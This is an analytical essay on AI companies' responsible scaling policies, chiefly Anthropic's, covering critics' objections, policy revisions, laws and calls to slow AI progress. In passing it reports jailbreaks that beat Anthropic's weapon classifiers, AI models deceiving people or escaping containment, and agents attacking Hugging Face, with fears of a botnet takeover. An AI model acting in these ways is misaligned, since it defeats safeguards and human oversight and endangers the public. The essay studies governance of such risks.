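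Engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models, so a similar figure for AI would have been little more than a guess. Campos anticipated this objection. He said the nuclear industry had started making such estimates in the 1970s, when it understood its own risks poorly, and had become more careful through practice. He seems right that even a rough published number would have helped, because outsiders could have argued with it. But he also admitted that the existing standards were weak and would need a lot of work before they suited general-purpose AI, so his alternative was unfinished too.

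Campos doubted that the drafts would improve in time. He asked for an example of any industry that had greatly strengthened its safety rules within five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes. Karnofsky replied that industry-wide standards often take years to revise, but that individual companies usually change their policies faster. Another defender of RSPs expected governments to get many chances to act as AI became more important to the economy, and thought Campos's objection made sense only if AI arrived too soon for that.

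Karnofsky himself thought if-then commitments might develop too slowly. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he sketched a timetable in which more institutions would publish commitments over the next one to two years, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and governments could begin to regulate "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", which meant late 2026 at the earliest. He warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities appeared within the next few years, the case that worried him most, nobody should assume that the commitments would be developed enough to contain them.

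The primer was also more cautious in tone than the 2023 post. Karnofsky presented the commitments as a way to prepare for AI risks without slowing technology unnecessarily, and left out his earlier statement that he would have liked the world to pause. He still said that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

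### Would a company really stop?

The first comment on Hubinger's post, by Anthony Aguirre (username aaguirre), defended the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the institute and, according to AI Frontiers' *Anthony Aguirre* page, later became its executive director. He argued that a company that pauses alone faces "the exact same competitive pressures" that made it race. He said it therefore has reasons not to pause and, if it does pause, to decide quickly that the danger is over. He wanted outside bodies to have the power to end a pause, and he wanted developers to have to show those bodies that going further was safe.

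Hubinger's advice to write the conditions for resuming into an RSP does not resolve this objection, because the company would still judge whether it had met them. In the Carnegie primer, Karnofsky more or less accepted Aguirre's point, writing that nobody should expect voluntary commitments, in the long run, to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic's conditions could force it to pause. One commenter on Karnofsky's post noted that the security requirements were measures the company could carry out whenever it liked. Another replied that the order mattered, because Anthropic would have to stop scaling if its security work fell behind. That is a real constraint, but a company can avoid such a pause by planning well, and the security requirements barely address what happens when nobody knows how to make a model safe.

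METR's escape clause dealt with competition more directly. Under METR's suggested terms, a developer could continue past its own limit if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, itself included. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that:

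- it was invoking the clause;
- its scaling was no longer safe;
- AI systems, including its own, posed catastrophic risks immediately and not just in some hypothetical future.

Few companies would want to sign such a confession, because it would give a government good grounds to shut them down. If one did sign, the government would at least have a clear warning from inside the industry.

Campos called this a "white knight clause" and thought it destroyed the commitment. He wrote that every leading AI company believes it is one of the good ones, so each could justify racing to protect the world from the others. He also doubted that having to inform the government would deter anyone, because if the authorities had been paying attention, they would already have restrained the reckless rival and no company would have needed the clause.

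The clause in Karnofsky's primer was looser than METR's, which depends on how dangerous the rivals are. His sample wording lets a company stop keeping its commitments if some developer that does not follow them "is close to building more capable models than ours", so a company could drop its promises simply because it was about to lose its lead. Karnofsky referred readers to METR for more detailed language. He hoped that no such developer was about to pull ahead, because the companies likely to build the next generation of leading models had mostly shown interest in if-then commitments.

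*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* (2025), a short forum post, offers a rough test of whether people stop when a condition is met. It lists conditions that someone might have set in 2020 for pausing AI development: a model appears to deceive people or pretends to be aligned, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some ability to act as an agent. According to the post, AI models had done or nearly done all of these things by 2025, and no pause had followed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went further than breaking out of containment in a toy example when they attacked Hugging Face.

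This is not a fair test of RSPs, because nobody had signed the imaginary commitments and the author chose the conditions knowing what had happened since. The condition about agents is so broad that a useful office assistant would meet it. But the example does show how people can get used to things they would once have found alarming, especially when each model is only slightly more capable than the last. A written commitment is supposed to prevent this by fixing the condition beforehand, which is harder if the company can revise it along the way.

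The post itself proposed acting as if the 2020 commitments had existed, and pausing until safety researchers agreed on which protections were needed and companies had put them in place. That would amount to an immediate pause, and Karnofsky had turned to conditional commitments to avoid having to ask for one.

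## What happened to the proposal between 2023 and 2026

Supporters of RSPs had expected companies to build protections faster because they had promised to build them, companies to improve the policies with practice, and governments to turn the results into law. Anthropic's policy offers the best evidence on all three expectations, partly because Karnofsky has written at length about working on it.

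### Did the commitments produce protections?

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. In his February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky called the result a partial success on misuse. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Researchers prioritized these largely because the RSP had put pressure on them to stop jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training).

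Karnofsky thought the policy helped even more with coordination. People with different bosses and other priorities had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep their cost low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partners selling the models used the classifiers too. Without something like the RSP, he thought, only some of them would have done their part, and the protection would have been weak.

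Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, still doubted that the protections were strong. He guessed that anyone could jailbreak any model to answer a particular question in about ten hours, which is little compared with the work of making a biological weapon. Other commenters pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 classifiers did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that jailbreak added that they had later beaten the biological filters too, in about 40 hours, and that the vulnerability had since been fixed. So the protections were real but could be beaten, and Karnofsky himself was unsure that they had been worth the effort.

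He had a more mixed view of the RSP's effect on security. Because of the RSP, Anthropic built up its security staff and skills faster and worked hard to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes a huge file of model weights harder to steal. But he worried that this had drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements. Employees also disagreed about the goal. Some thought ASL-3 meant stopping even a technically sophisticated colleague with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available.

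Anthropic settled that question on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, by amending the policy to leave out theft by sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), few employees could steal a model, and the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. This may well be right, but outsiders have trouble telling how much a standard constrained a company that relaxed it in the month it had to meet it.

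People generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protection against state-backed thieves once models could greatly help state weapons programmes or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, "potentially for years", or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Habryka wrote that he had repeatedly told Anthropic's staff that this level of security was unachievable, and that nearly all of them had dismissed him.

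Karnofsky concluded that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. That is sensible advice about targets, but the promise to pause was meant for cases where the protections could not be ready in time. In 2023 he had thought the world was in that situation. By 2026 Anthropic's policy was close to requiring the pause he had wanted, but only for Anthropic.

### What version 3.0 changed

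Anthropic had been revising its policy since 2024, and many of the changes loosened its commitments. In October 2024 it stopped treating the autonomy test from version 1.0 as an automatic trigger for ASL-3. It also doubled the longest gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and removed the fixed sixfold safety margin. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. Some changes were ordinary corrections. Anthropic had found, for example, that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also added a danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Karnofsky had been right, against Campos, that a company could revise its policy quickly, but the revisions did not always make the policy stricter.

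The largest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, took effect on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky had pushed for it for about a year and led the work. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any company whose AI can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams make a strong argument that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing that AI. Anthropic itself promises experimental security projects, central records of its AI development, systematic checks on how its models behave, and public reports on the results. It wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

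Two new kinds of document replaced the old requirements. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for Anthropic's protections. The company grades itself against these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and explains whether the benefits justify it. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

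Some promises to delay remain. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
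| Strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes AI doubling the pace of AI progress, or expects it to. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

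The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor protections or will not show what protections it has. In that case, Anthropic has no duty to delay. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover, but this leaves the decision to Anthropic.

The previous policy also had an escape clause, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Mowshowitz complained that under the new policy Anthropic could cross such a threshold first.

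### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky's main reason was the "grey zone", the period in which a developer cannot show that a model's risk is low or make a convincing case that it is high. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that its models made biological attacks much more likely, even though it had supported a large randomised trial. Anthropic explained in its version 3.0 announcement that it could not call its models safe because they passed most of the quick tests for dangerous capabilities, but that these tests could not prove the models were dangerous either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models came out before the studies finished.

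METR's original escape clause had assumed that a company would know when to announce an immediate catastrophic risk. Karnofsky now thought it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to keep people safe but late enough to convince governments. A company that paused while the risk was still unclear would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He believed some companies not far behind would see the pause as an opportunity.

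He also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff decided a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to pause or slow down, which would hurt the company badly and, he thought, do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the protections were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

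A commenter called aysja drew the opposite conclusion from these facts. If nobody can measure the risk, aysja argued, no company knows whether it is acting safely, which is a reason for more caution. And if the prospect of a pause tempts Anthropic to understate danger, that casts doubt on its ability to govern itself. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that stricter commitments are not always safer.

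He has a point that people write more candid reports when candour does not shut down their company. But version 3.0 gets that candour by removing the consequence. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quoted, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without the single moment of alarm that an if-then commitment was supposed to create.

### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

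Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. When a commenter quoted *We're Not Ready*, he answered that the post had described a consensus leading to regulation. He said this would have been a strange thing to emphasise if he had been hoping for companies to pause voluntarily.

The 2023 post mostly supports Karnofsky, but he also argued there that if public support for strict rules was weak, it would be much better for companies' own standards to include a promise to pause. By his own account, support was weak, and he led the work of removing the promise.

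Habryka complained about other people at Anthropic, who had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance. He did not accuse Karnofsky of inconsistency. As a written example, he cited Hubinger, who had scolded a critic for missing how clearly the policy committed Anthropic to pausing. Hubinger replied that he had only been describing what the text required at the time, and that he had always said RSPs depended on becoming regulation. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them.

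Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. Mowshowitz quoted him as saying that the first policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement". Thomas included himself in the criticism, but thought Habryka had picked a bad example in Hubinger. Outsiders had also taken the commitments to be firm. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause if the required protections were not ready.

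Anthropic always kept the right to revise its policy, but let people believe that it would not use that right to remove its promise to pause. Habryka thought the old policy unworkable and was glad that Anthropic dropped it, but he wanted the company held responsible for having made the promise.

One commenter also noted that Karnofsky stood to become a billionaire through his marriage when Anthropic went public. His financial interests could have biased him either way in 2023, but in 2026 they clearly favoured dropping a rule that might have halted the company's work.

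### Conditional or immediate?

Habryka wrote that, about three years earlier, people worried about AI had had to choose between pressing governments to slow it down directly and building tests and conditional commitments. He roughly estimated that 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved to the conditional plan, which he thought had failed. Others disputed the estimate, and he later conceded that he had overstated some of his figures. Another commenter, who had evidently viewed RSPs more favourably, disagreed with significant parts of his argument but told him, "I think your perspective on RSPs aged better than mine".

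Karnofsky agreed that some of the original hopes for RSPs looked untenable. But he thought events counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause, since he had seen roughly no political appetite for one. He added that companies had at least started testing for dangerous capabilities and adding protections to match. Habryka replied that he had never expected a sudden pause in 2023. He had wanted measures that would slow companies down immediately, such as making them liable for harm or restricting new data centres, and thought these had gained more support than conditional rules.

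In the same exchange Karnofsky gave up much of the first half of *We're Not Ready*. He wrote that, in hindsight, a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point where the original RSP implied it, because the world would have lost many chances to do useful alignment research and learn about AI, for almost no reduction in catastrophic risk. Belrose had made a similar argument against pausing at the time. Karnofsky's new view also makes the timing of Anthropic's change more awkward, because Anthropic had just stopped promising to pause at the danger points where he now thought a pause would be better than an earlier one. The two positions are compatible, since he was comparing global pauses and opposed committing one company to stop alone.

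### The laws that followed

Anthropic noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own RSP. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice then began to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky saw this as real progress, but thought no government had come close to requiring ambitious protections or a pause under stated conditions.

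A commenter disagreed, quoting Measure 4.2 of the EU code, which allows a company to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the company has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This is formally a conditional pause, but the commenter observed that companies decide what is acceptable using the methods in their own RSPs. The California and New York laws likewise require developers to follow their own frameworks, and after version 3.0 Anthropic could follow its framework without ever having to pause alone. Karnofsky had hoped that lawmakers would treat company policies as a minimum. Where the law mainly requires companies to follow their own policies, a company can reduce its legal obligations by loosening its policy.

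American opinion looked more favourable by late 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October, found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it, so the poll does not show majority support for a pause.

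Congress had passed no such law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals, each of which would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before an advanced model is released, and another would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The proposals were much closer to what Karnofsky had hoped for in 2023 than the laws already in force were, but one was still a discussion draft.

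### Pacing instead of pausing

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

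Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
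3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. As in a conditional pause, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. This outside confirmation would partly answer Aguirre's earlier objection that a company should not judge its own readiness. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his three steps did not include a capability threshold that would force a company to stop.

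He also thought the pauses people proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that by 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

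Amodei returned to the subject in a second essay in November, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. By delaying the run, Anthropic did more than ask others to slow down, which is some evidence against the view that no leading company will ever hold back while its rivals continue. But Karnofsky had predicted only that none would slow down "by a significant amount" because of an RSP, and six weeks may not be significant. A delay with a minimum length also differs from a conditional pause, which lasts until the missing protections are in place.

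The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, objected that the situation called for an immediate pause and international negotiation. Amodei's own figures support the group on the length of the delay, since six weeks is only about 6-12% of the extra year or two he hoped for. But the figures don't show how to get a longer pause, and Congress had not yet passed even a conditional one.
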